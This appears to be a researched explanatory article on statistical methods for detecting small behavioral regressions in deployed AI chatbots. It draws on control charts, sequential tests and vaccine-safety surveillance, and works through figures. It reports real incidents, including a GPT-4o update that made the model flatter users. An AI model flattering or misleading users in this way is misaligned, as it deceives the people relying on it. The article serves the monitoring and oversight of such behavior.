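# Detecting small behavioral regressions in a widely deployed AI model

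## What counts as a small regression

A behavioral regression is an unintended change for the worse in how often a deployed AI model does something, such as flattering its users or inventing facts. The term comes from software engineering, where a regression is a fault that a new version introduces into something that used to work. Such a fault is often obvious in ordinary software, as when a button stops working for everyone. Regressions are harder to detect in a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, because a good version and a slightly worse one both write mostly good replies and some bad ones, differing only in the proportion.

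Companies therefore look for regressions by counting. They sample turns (a turn is one reply by the model in a conversation) and use a grader, a program that is usually another language model, to label each turn as showing the behavior or not. Then they compare the share of flagged turns with the earlier share.

Comparing single replies is not a reliable way to detect a regression, because the same model gives different replies to the same question. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two older models 20 or 30 times each. With the temperature, which controls how much chance affects word choice, set to zero, the number of distinct answers from OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was still about 24% of the number of runs. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. These figures overstate how much the behavior varied,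 because Nicholson measured wording and two differently worded answers can mean the same thing. They still show that a different reply is not evidence that the model has changed.

### The parts of a deployed model

What users call "the model" has several parts, and a company can change one of them while leaving the rest alone.

Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine which words it is likely to produce. The weights change when the company trains the model further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, released in April 2025, that the company had expected to be "fairly subtle" but whose new training made the model flatter people.

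The system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Editing it takes minutes and doesn't require retraining the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that in April 2026 the company added two sentences about response length to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, and later measured a 3% drop on one evaluation.

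Product settings control how the product calls the model, such as how long the model may reason before it answers or how much of the earlier conversation it receives. Soon after Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, users reported that the tool felt less intelligent.

The serving software comes last. It distributes requests among machines and computes the next word from the weights and text. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and each needs its own optimizations. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes Anthropic's account of how three bugs in this infrastructure lowered the quality of Claude's replies in August and September 2025.

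These regressions may not show up in the metrics that operators of a web service normally track, such as uptime, the share of requests that fail, and response time. A flattering reply arrives as quickly as an honest one, and the server records both as successes. Anthropic changed Claude Code's reasoning effort to cut waiting times, so a chart of response times would probably have looked better after the change. Watching for new weights would not have helped either, because the weights stayed the same through all three of the changes behind that spring's complaints, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

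### Three things that move a measured rate

Suppose the share of flattering turns rose from 5% last month to 5.5% this month. The 5% is the baseline rate, meaning how often the behavior occurred before the suspected change. (For rare behaviors, a rate per 100,000 turns is easier to read; 5% is 5,000 per 100,000.) The model may have gotten worse, but the rate also depends on the traffic mix (who uses the model and what they ask) and on how the behavior is measured.

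The mix of traffic changes a good deal. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70% of all usage. Suppose a model flatters in 3% of work turns and 7% of other turns. With 53% of turns outside work, the overall rate is 0.47 × 3% + 0.53 × 7% = 5.12%. With 70%, it is 0.30 × 3% + 0.70 × 7% = 5.80%. The measured rate rises by 0.68 percentage points even though the model hasn't changed. A shift in the other direction could just as easily hide a real regression.

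That shift was gradual, but a product launch can change the mix within weeks. Messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8% of the total after OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). In the same data, people over 35 send a growing share of messages in nearly every country. Language matters too, since a model may behave differently in Portuguese than in English. Over half of active users now mainly use a language other than English, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026).

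The measuring procedure is the grader plus the rules for choosing which turns it grades. Suppose a company updates its grader, and the new version wrongly flags one more of every 200 innocent turns. With about 95% of turns innocent, the measured rate rises by nearly half a percentage point. Changing which turns are selected can also shift the rate. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured misbehavior in ChatGPT conversations but excluded business accounts, temporary chats and anything with a file attached. Their rates apply only to the remaining traffic, and including attachments could change them even if the model stayed the same. The team froze its graders' instructions before comparing releases.

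Williams and colleagues compared how much misbehavior rates varied within a single deployment with how much they changed from one deployment to the next. The variation within a deployment was larger for the median category of misbehavior, but the change between deployments was larger for the categories that moved most. Traffic doesn't account for all of the variation within deployments, because OpenAI was also updating system prompts during those months, which changed the deployed model without changing its name.

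A company can separate these causes by keeping a random share of users on the old version (a holdback group). Both versions then receive the same traffic mix at the same time, and one frozen grader can label the turns from both. Any remaining difference is due to either the model or chance.

### How many graded turns a change needs

We can calculate how much a measured rate is likely to vary by chance. A sample of 1,000 turns from a model with a true rate of 5% should contain about 50 flagged turns, but 40 or 60 would not be unusual. An observed rate of 6% in a sample of that size is therefore weak evidence of a regression.

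A statistical test raises an alert when the observed difference crosses a threshold. An alert when nothing has changed is a false alarm. The test's power for a given size of change is the probability that it raises an alert when a change of that size is real. By convention, many testers accept false alarms in 5% of tests where nothing has changed (the "5% significance level") and ask for 80% power, which means the test misses one in five real regressions of the size it was designed to detect. The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that the test would detect with a stated probability, here 80%.

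For two groups of equal size, with true rates p₁ before and p₂ after, the standard formula for the number of graded turns (sampled turns that a grader has labeled) is:

n per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The bracket measures noise. Each turn either shows the behavior or does not, and the variance of that outcome, a measure of its spread, is p(1 − p). Averaging over n turns divides the variance by n. The variance of the difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances, so the bracket divided by n is the variance of the observed difference. Its square root is the standard error, roughly how far the observed difference typically falls from the true one by chance.

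The 7.84 comes from the two conventions. Keeping false alarms at 5% puts the test's threshold at 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. A true change of 1.96 standard errors would cross that threshold only half the time, since chance would push the observed difference below it as often as above. For 80% power, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.80 in total, and 2.80 squared is 7.84. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives the formula.

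For a rise from 5% to 5.5%, the two noise terms are 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and 0.055 × 0.945 = 0.0520, which add up to 0.0995. Multiplying by 7.84 gives 0.780. Dividing that by the square of the change, 0.005² = 0.000025, shows that the test needs about 31,200 graded turns per group, or 62,400 in total. At that size, the standard error is about 0.18 percentage points, and the test raises an alert when the observed rates differ by at least 0.35 points.

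The formula divides by the square of the change, so smaller changes take many more graded turns to detect. Detecting a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 8,150 graded turns per group, while a rise from 5% to 5.25% takes about 122,000. With 1,000 graded turns per group, the minimum detectable change is about three percentage points, from 5% to roughly 8.1%. A regression is small when it lies near or below the minimum detectable change of the checks that the company actually runs, so the same regression can be small for one company and obvious to another that grades more turns.

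These are best-case numbers. The formula treats the grader's labels as correct and every turn as independent, although 50 turns from one user carry less information than 50 turns from 50 users. It also applies only to a single test, run once, with a sample size fixed in advance. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehavior. Testing that many at the 5% level produces an average of one false alarm per round when nothing has changed. If a company repeats the round every day, its employees will soon start ignoring the alerts.

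### Small rates and large numbers

For more serious behavior, changes much smaller than a half-point rise in flattery matter. An example is a hypothetical rise of 5 harmful turns per 100,000, or 0.005 percentage points.

Whether a regression is small depends on the number of turns. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a "collective" total of 1.2 billion weekly users. The company has not published a matching count of messages, so the number of turns per user has to be assumed. By July 2025, 700 million users were sending 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, according to a paper by Chatterji and colleagues quoted in National Review. If people still send as many messages, and each gets one reply, 1.2 billion users generate about 31 billion turns a week. A rise of five harmful turns per 100,000 would then add about 1.5 million harmful turns a week, or about 220,000 a day. Even if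 every user received only one reply a week, the same rise would add 60,000 harmful turns a week.

If a regression adds one harmful turn in every 20,000, a user with 26 turns a week would see an extra one about every 15 years. Neither users nor the company's own staff can detect that by using the product. It shows up only in a count over a great many users, and because the behavior is so rare, the sample has to be far larger than the 31,200 turns in the flattery example.

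The same rise in a rate also affects more people as the audience grows. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The collective total 17 months later was more than twice that. One lesson OpenAI drew from the episode was that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch".

A large user base also produces a lot of data. On the assumptions above, users receive about 51,000 replies a second, so collecting the 62,400 turns needed to detect the rise from 5% to 5.5% takes little more than a second. Yet regressions have gone unseen for weeks. According to Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), a bug degraded a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, 2025. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early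 March 2026 and fixed the last of the causes on April 20.

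## Control charts and sequential tests, 1924 to 1971

A deployed model can get worse on any day, so a company has to keep testing it. Factories had the same problem a century ago. A machine's defect rate could rise from 1% to 1.2%, and inspectors had to detect the change from samples. Their methods apply directly to models, with flagged turns counted instead of defective parts.

### Shewhart's control chart

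Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first control chart in a memorandum dated May 16, 1924, according to NIST's *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*. Shewhart meant the chart to show whether variations in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant, according to the memo's text, which appears in Hunter's post *The First Control Chart*. Statisticians would now call it a p-chart, with p for proportion, according to Wheeler's *A History of the Chart for Individual Values* (2024).

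To use such a chart, an inspector plots the share of defective items in each new sample. A center line marks the baseline rate, and two limits lie three standard errors above and below it. A point outside the limits raises an alert.

Suppose a company grades 10,000 turns a day for a behavior with a baseline rate of 1%. The daily share of turns showing the behavior has a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.1 percentage points, so control limits set three standard errors from the baseline are 0.7% and 1.3%. If the rate doesn't change, chance puts a point outside these limits about once in 370 days. If the true rate rises to 1.1%, the daily share crosses the upper limit only when it lands 0.2 points above its new average, which happens about one day in 44.

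The chart is slow here because it compares each day with the limit separately. Ten days in a row near 1.1% would be good evidence of a rise, but none of them crosses the limit. Factories tried to fix this with extra rules, such as an alert after a long run of points on the same side of the center line. Those rules catch small shifts sooner, but the standard set also produces a false alarm about every 90 samples instead of every 370.

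### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Sequential analysis, a better way to combine evidence, came out of the Second World War. *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* (Coleman) recounts how Abraham Wald developed it after Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis, then analysts in a US government statistics group at Columbia University, came across a decision problem. Wald published the result in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). A sequential test lets the user check results repeatedly as data arrive while still controlling false alarms.

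Wald's test compares two hypotheses, for example that the rate is 1% and that it is 1.2%. The likelihood ratio of a turn is the probability of its label under the second hypothesis divided by the probability under the first. This is 1.2/1, or 1.2, for a flagged turn and 98.8/99, or about 0.998, for an unflagged one. Multiplying the ratios of all the turns gives the ratio for the whole sample. Adding their natural logarithms is easier, so each flagged turn adds 0.182 to a running sum and each unflagged turn subtracts 0.00202.

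The sum starts at zero, and the test ends when the sum reaches one of two boundaries. The tester accepts a rate of 1.2% if the sum reaches the upper boundary and 1% if it reaches the lower one. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, Wald's approximate boundaries are ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.77 and ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.56. When the sum reaches 2.77, the data are 16 times as likely under a rate of 1.2% as under 1%.

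A fixed-sample test for a rise above a known baseline needs about 16,300 graded turns for the same error rates. Wald's test needs about 10,000 on average if the true rate is 1.2%, and about 7,500 if it is 1%. It saves turns by stopping early when the evidence is clear. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same power needs fewer observations on average under either hypothesis. The size of the saving depends on the error rates. *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* (Doerks, Ekström and Wang, 2026) derives precise bounds on it for a continuous version of the problem.

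The proof does not cover true rates between the two hypotheses, where Wald's test can need more data than a fixed sample, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test*. With both error rates at one in 1,000 and a true rate of 1.1%, the running sum has almost no tendency to rise or fall, so the test takes about 129,000 turns on average, compared with 104,000 for the fixed sample.

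Wald's test stops once it reaches a decision. Researchers later adapted it to monitor vaccines. A company could try to keep it running by removing the lower boundary, but evidence that the model was fine last month would then offset evidence that it is worse today. Over 30 normal days at 10,000 graded turns a day, the test's running sum falls to about −54. If the rate then rose to 1.2%, the sum would take about 28 days to return to zero.

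### Page's cumulative sum chart

The statistician E. S. Page solved this problem in 1954 by not letting the sum fall below zero. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, works like this:

1. Start the sum at zero.
2. For each graded turn, add its log likelihood ratio. In the example, that is +0.182 for a flagged turn and −0.00202 for an unflagged one.
3. If the sum is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. If the sum reaches a threshold h, raise an alert. Otherwise, go on to the next turn.

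At a true rate of 1%, the sum loses about 0.018 per 100 turns on average, so it keeps returning to zero. At 1.2%, it gains about 0.019 per 100 turns on average and eventually reaches the threshold. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, explain why the reset works: the sum always equals the largest total one could get by starting Wald's sum at any earlier turn. The chart therefore covers every possible date of the change while storing only one number.

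The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* demonstrates the difference with 15 simulated measurements whose average rises after the seventh. None of the 15 points crosses the limits of a Shewhart chart. The cumulative sum chart raises an alert at the twelfth. The chapter also calculates how long each chart takes on average to detect shifts of various sizes, using a cumulative sum chart tuned to a shift of one standard error. With one point a day and a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, its results translate roughly as follows:

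| True rate after the change | Shift in standard errors | Days to an alert, Shewhart chart | Days to an alert, cumulative sum chart |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.00% (no change) | 0 | 370 | 465 |
| 1.05% | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1.10% | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 1.20% | 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 1.30% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The cumulative sum chart detects the two smallest shifts about four times as fast as Shewhart's chart, with fewer false alarms. Shewhart's chart detects the largest shift slightly faster, so many operators run both.

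### Lorden's bound on detection delay

The first row of the table gives each chart's average run length to false alarm, which is the average time, or number of graded turns, before an alert when nothing has changed. Page proposed this measure. An ordinary false-alarm probability is less useful for a chart that runs indefinitely, because such a chart will eventually raise a false alarm.

Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the detection delay, the time between a change and the alert. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how good this tradeoff can be. Lorden measured the average delay in the worst case, meaning that the change comes at the least favorable moment, after the least favorable data. If γ is the required average run length to false alarm, the shortest achievable delay is, to first order:

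delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old one. It is the average log likelihood ratio per turn after the change, which measures how much evidence a typical turn provides for the new rate over the old one. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and no amount of data can distinguish them.

Suppose that a behavior rises from 1% to 1.2% and the company accepts one false alarm per 10 million graded turns. At 10,000 graded turns a day, that is one every 1,000 days. A turn after the change has a 1.2% chance of being flagged and a 98.8% chance of not being flagged, so:

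D = 0.012 × ln(0.012/0.010) + 0.988 × ln(0.988/0.990) = 0.002188 − 0.001998 = 0.00019

The logarithm of 10 million is 16.1. Dividing by 0.00019 gives a delay of about 85,000 graded turns, or eight to nine days.

This figure is too pessimistic, as the table's 4.0 days for the same rise suggests. "To first order" means that the formula becomes accurate as γ grows without limit while the change stays the same size. For a change this small, 10 million turns is not long enough. Setting Page's threshold at 16.1 guarantees at least 10 million turns between false alarms, but the true average is far higher. A standard approximation treats the sum as a continuous random motion and gives:

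- run length to false alarm ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.000179
- delay ≈ (h − 1) / 0.00019

The 0.000179 is the average amount the sum loses per turn before the change. With h = 16.1, false alarms would be about 56 billion turns apart. A threshold of 7.5 is enough to keep them 10 million turns apart, and it gives a delay of about 34,000 turns, or three to four days. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that Page's rule is exactly optimal, not just optimal in the limit, so no method could do much better under the same assumptions. Lorden's formula is still useful as a quick, cautious estimate. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) revisits it for the case where the change gets smaller as the required run length grows.

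In the formula, making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the logarithm, which lengthens the delay by about 12,000 turns. Halving the rise, so that the new rate is 1.1%, reduces D to 0.000049 and lengthens the first-order delay to about 330,000 turns. As with a fixed sample, detecting a change half as large takes about four times as much data.

### Where a chatbot breaks the assumptions

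These calculations assume a known baseline, independent observations and a change whose size the company has specified in advance, but none of these assumptions holds for a chatbot.

A company has to estimate its baseline, and an estimate from one day's 10,000 graded turns has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. If the company believes the rate is 1% when it has always been 1.1%, the chart with a threshold of 7.5 raises a false alarm after about 140,000 turns on average, or two weeks, instead of 1,000 days. Estimating the baseline from a million turns would reduce the standard error to 0.01 points, but that takes 100 days, and the traffic mix can shift in the meantime. Some versions of the chart allow for unknown baseline parameters. *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution* shows that simply plugging in the values that best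 fit the data may not achieve the shortest detection delay, even to first order.

Turns within a conversation are not independent either, since a user who likes one flattering reply may ask for another. If flagged turns still make up 1% of the total but arrive in groups of three, the same threshold of 7.5 gives a false alarm about every 150,000 turns instead of every 10 million. This happens because a modest number of conversations can push the sum over the threshold by chance.

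Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that monitoring should start from the whole interaction instead of individual replies. Each step consists of a prompt, a reply and any feedback, and the next prompt may depend on everything before it. Xie argues that the monitor should look for a change in the conditional distribution of a score given the past. For a cumulative sum chart, this means calculating each likelihood ratio from the probability of a flag given the earlier turns. If one flattering reply makes another more likely even in a healthy model, the second should add less to the sum than the first.

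Xie sets the alarm threshold to control false alarms under a reference regime. A company could replay logged traffic from a period with no known regression and count the alerts. Grading only one turn per user would be simpler and would remove the dependence within conversations, although a news event can still lead many users to ask similar questions on the same day. Xie's article is a proposal and includes no trial on real traffic. The theory behind it is older. Bartroff and Tartakovsky report that Lai extended Lorden's bound to dependent data in 1998, provided that the average log likelihood ratio per observation converges to a constant. Whether chatbot traffic is stable enough to meet this condition is an open question, since the users and their prompts keep changing.

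Finally, someone has to choose the rate the chart is tuned to detect, here 1.2%. With that choice, the sum tends to rise only when the true rate is above about 1.1%. If the rate rises to 1.05% and stays there, the sum still tends to fall, and an alert takes about 82 days on average, compared with about 31 for a chart tuned to 1.05%. The size of an unintended change isn't known in advance, so Lorden also analyzed a version that searches over possible sizes. Designers of online experiments later took up the same problem. Even Lorden's version can detect changes only in behaviors that the company has already decided to grade.

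## Drug and vaccine safety monitoring, 1961 to 2021

Drug regulators often don't know which harm to look for, because trials before approval are too small to reveal rare ones. Thalidomide, a sedative also prescribed for morning sickness, was on sale for several years before anyone linked it to birth defects. According to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, the Australian doctor William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* in 1961 that up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken the drug had malformations, compared with the usual 1.5%. Widukind Lenz raised the same suspicion in Germany.

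A thirteenfold rise in a conspicuous defect is large enough for one doctor to notice. Governments then set up systems to collect such observations. Britain started its Yellow Card scheme in the mid-1960s, and the World Health Organization began pooling reports from ten countries in 1968. The number of countries had grown to 165 by 2019, according to *WHODrug*. Doctors and patients submit most of these reports voluntarily when they suspect that a drug has done harm.

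Such reports alone don't show the rate of a harm, because the regulator usually doesn't know how many people took the drug or how many cases went unreported.

### Signals from reports alone

Disproportionality analysis works around the missing denominator by comparing reports with other reports. It asks whether a particular reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. Here is an invented example:

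| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New drug | 6 | 194 | 200 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 3% of the reports about the new drug and 1% of the reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is the first percentage divided by the second, here 3. In drug safety, a signal is a statistical hint of harm that calls for investigation but does not prove a cause. In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) set three minimum criteria for a signal, which are at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce, and a value of 4 corresponds roughly to the 5% significance level. The new drug meets all three criteria, because it has six cases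 where chance would produce about two, a ratio of 3 and a chi-squared value of about 8.

Evans and colleagues applied the criteria to British reports on 15 newly marketed drugs and found 481 signals. Of these, 70% were already known reactions and 13% probably came from the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, or about 82 signals, needed further evaluation. The criteria are still in use. *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* applies them alongside three other measures and accepts a signal only if all four detect it.

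Ratios based on very few reports are unreliable. If a drug has only two reports and one is of liver failure, its ratio is 50. Evans and colleagues therefore required at least three cases. Bate and colleagues (1998) and DuMouchel (1999) instead used Bayesian statistics, which start from an assumption about how large such ratios usually are and give the data more weight as reports accumulate. DuMouchel estimated that assumption from all the drug and reaction pairs in the database. Both Bayesian methods shrink a ratio toward 1 when there is little evidence behind it.

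A simplified version of Bate's method adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number of reports before dividing. One report against an expected 0.02 then gives 1.5/0.52, or 2.9 instead of 50. The six reports in the table, against an expected 2.0, give 2.6 instead of 3. With 300 reports against an expected 100, the ratio falls only from 3 to 2.99.

Shrinkage doesn't correct for how people decide what to report. In Britain, people are thought to report only about 10% of serious reactions and 2–4% of others, according to *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals*. Under-reporting would cancel out of the ratio if it affected every drug and reaction equally, but it doesn't. Suppose patients sent in another 200 reports about the new drug, all of them about a harmless rash. Liver failure would fall to 1.5% of the drug's reports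 and the ratio to 1.5, below the threshold, even though the drug's effect on the liver hadn't changed.

Publicity distorts the data too. A news story about a drug prompts doctors to report cases they would otherwise have ignored, including old ones, so the number of reports can jump even when the risk hasn't changed.

A third problem is masking, in which a large number of reports linking one drug to a side effect hides the same signal for another drug. Suppose the database also contained 4,000 reports about an older drug, half of them of liver failure. Liver failure's share of reports among other drugs would rise from 1% to 2.9%, and the new drug's ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.04. If analysts know which drug is causing the masking, they can remove its reports and recalculate.

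### A rare harm and a common one

The US Food and Drug Administration licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, on August 31, 1998. By July 7, 1999, VAERS, the country's voluntary reporting system for vaccines, had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with intussusception, a condition in which one segment of bowel folds into another and blocks it. These figures come from *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

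Fifteen cases was not many, given how often infants get this illness anyway. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses by June 1, and the weeks following those doses add up to about 28,700 infant-years. New York hospitals had been admitting 51 infants per 100,000 a year with the illness, so chance alone would produce 14 to 16 cases within a week of a dose. VAERS had received reports of only 11 such cases.

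The comparison with earlier reports looked much worse. In the preceding eight years, VAERS had received four reports of intussusception after all other vaccines combined, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*. Cases that followed vaccination by chance had evidently gone unreported, so the new reports had to be compared with the usual number of reports rather than the usual number of illnesses. The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose.

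CDC recommended suspending the rotavirus vaccine on July 16, 1999, ten and a half months after licensing, before it had proof that the vaccine caused intussusception. In early data from a California health plan, intussusception was 5.7 times as common in the week after vaccination, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50, which included no effect. CDC reasoned that a pause would do little harm because more data would arrive within months and the next rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country. A later study of 429 infants with intussusception and 1,763 healthy infants found that the risk was 37 times as high three to seven days after the first dose.

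By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August. Publicity probably caused most of the increase from 15, since doctors had stopped giving the vaccine in July. CDC estimates that about half of all cases of this illness go unreported, far below the usual estimates for drugs.

Voluntary reports were much less effective at detecting harm from rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx from 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib than in those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Because the trial had no placebo group, it couldn't show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial it had designed to study bowel polyps showed the same harm compared with a placebo.

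Graham, Campen and colleagues (2005), in *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*, used the records of a California health plan to compare painkillers. They found a 34% higher chance of coronary heart disease with rofecoxib than with other drugs of its kind, and calculated that it may have caused 88,000 to 140,000 excess cases since its launch, according to The Tan Sheet's *Graham Vioxx study*. The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield caused one extra case of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants. Over 500,000 infants received it, which implies roughly 45 to 100 extra cases. Voluntary reporting caught the harm from RotaShield but not the harm from rofecoxib, which affected about a thousand times as many people.

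Heart attacks are so common that an extra one doesn't look unusual. If a doctor has 100 patients on rofecoxib, each with a 1% yearly risk of a heart attack, a 34% increase in risk adds about one heart attack every three years, and nothing distinguishes it from the others. Disproportionality analysis doesn't help, because a ratio of 1.34 would fall below the threshold of 2 even if reports matched the true risks exactly. Drazen (2005), in *COX-2 Inhibitors*, concluded more generally that voluntary reporting systems can reveal a rise in rare events such as sudden liver failure, but that a rise in common events is much harder to see and matters more for public health.

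Counting all heart attacks might have given an earlier hint. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) looked back at two Boston hospitals and found that heart attack admissions had risen two standard deviations above normal by January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib's introduction. That is weak evidence on its own, because a monthly count gets that high by chance about once in four years, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for.

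### Counting everyone

Active surveillance searches health records for possible harms instead of waiting for someone to report them. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which CDC and four health plans started in 1990, links each member's vaccinations to later diagnoses in clinics and hospitals. By 2013 it had grown to more than nine million members (Davis, 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*). Because the plans know who was vaccinated and who fell ill, researchers can calculate rates of illness, and since 2005 they have done so weekly for new vaccines. In 2007 Congress ordered the FDA to monitor medicines through electronic health data, and the agency then built Sentinel, a larger network for drugs. Insurers keep their own records and run the FDA's queries on them.

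Complete records can still produce a wrong result. Before starting the weekly checks, the Datalink team tested its method on old data, including data from a switch to a whooping cough vaccine known to cause fewer seizures than the one it replaced. The analysis instead linked the new vaccine to more seizures. Recorded seizures had been rising for years, most likely because the health plans had got better at collecting data, and the rise was large enough to reverse the result. The expected difference appeared only after the team corrected for the trend.

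The team first used Wald's sequential test, which requires the user to choose in advance the size of increase to look for. Davis recounts that on one new childhood vaccine, a test for a 20% increase and a test for a doubling gave opposite results. Suppose, for example, that 46 cases occur where 38 were expected, an increase of about 21%. The log likelihood ratio for a 20% increase over no increase is +0.8, which slightly favors a risk. The ratio for a doubling over no increase is −6.1, because 46 is much closer to 38 than to 76, so a test that compares only those two options would indicate that the vaccine is safe.

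Martin Kulldorff, a statistician on the project, solved the problem by letting the data choose the size. For c observed and m expected cases, the log likelihood ratio for a rate R times the expected one is c ln(R) − (R − 1)m. This is largest when R equals the observed ratio, c/m. Substituting that value gives the maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT:

statistic = c ln(c/m) − (c − m), when c is greater than m

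The statistic is zero unless c exceeds m. The formula treats c as a Poisson count, the usual model for rare events that occur independently. The system raises an alert when the statistic reaches a threshold, which depends on how long surveillance may run. The user sets this limit in advance as a number of expected cases. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, calculated exact thresholds. With a limit of 100 expected cases and a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period, the threshold is 3.95. A single test would need a threshold of about 1.35, so being able to test at any time roughly triples the threshold.

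Their results can be translated to a chatbot. Assume a behavior with a baseline rate of 5 per 100,000 turns, 10,000 graded turns a day and a limit of 200 expected cases, or 4 million turns:

| True rate per 100,000 turns | Expected cases at the alert, on average | Graded turns | Days |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.5 | 33.0 | 660,000 | 66 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 192,000 | 19 |
| 15 | 3.0 | 60,000 | 6 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 6,400 | less than 1 |

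With that limit, the test detects all four increases almost every time. Kulldorff and Silva also found that the test can raise an alert too easily at the start, when a single case may cross the threshold. Requiring at least three cases before an alert allows a lower threshold later. With a limit of 20 expected cases, this raises the power to detect a doubling from 92.1% to 93.6% and shortens the average wait from 6.96 expected cases to 6.62.

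MaxSPRT is better suited to a product's launch than to years of monitoring because, like Wald's test, it adds up all the evidence since the start. Suppose a model runs normally until 500 cases have occurred where 500 were expected, and a fault then doubles the rate. With a limit of 1,000 expected cases, the statistic would reach the threshold after roughly 72 more expected cases, compared with about ten if the fault had been present from the start. Page's cumulative sum chart avoids this delay.

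### Seizures after a combined vaccine

In September 2005 the FDA licensed MMRV, which combines the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine (MMR) with the chickenpox vaccine. In 2007 the Datalink began checking it weekly for six outcomes. In the week of February 11, 2007, the researchers counted 59 seizures within 42 days of vaccination among 25,779 doses, compared with 38 expected from earlier rates, according to Pediatric News (2008).

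The statistic is 59 × ln(59/38) − 21, or about 4.96. That exceeds every threshold in Kulldorff and Silva's table, including the 4.32 for a limit of 1,000 expected cases. The signal came about a year after the network's doctors gave their first doses, partly because the weekly checks began late.

Voluntary reports gave little sign of the problem. By the end of September 2007, VAERS held 712 reports about MMRV in children aged 12 to 23 months, but only five described seizures 5 to 12 days after a dose of MMRV alone. Izurieta, Hua and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of the Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella (MMRV) vaccine*, judged the reports consistent with the pre-licensing trials, which had found more fever and rash. About one in 25 young children has a seizure with a fever at some point, so parents and doctors had little reason to blame the vaccine.

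The signal still needed confirmation, because seizures can rise above earlier rates for reasons other than vaccination. Researchers used a self-controlled design, which compares people with themselves at different times. Of the 93 seizures in the 42 days after MMRV, 45 fell on days 7 to 10. If vaccination had no effect, about nine would have fallen on those four days. A child's age, family history and health plan can't explain the cluster, because they are the same on day 8 as on day 30. Seizures also clustered on those days after separate MMR and chickenpox injections, but less strongly (44 of 164 seizures).

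A larger study, *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*, compared 83,107 children who received MMRV with 376,354 who received the separate injections. Seizures on days 7 to 10 were 1.98 times as common after MMRV, or one extra seizure with fever for every 2,300 doses. The self-controlled analysis gave a ratio of 1.92. The researchers believed this was the first confirmation of a signal from a real-time surveillance system. Staff also read the medical records of 451 children with a recorded seizure and confirmed the seizure in 94% of them.

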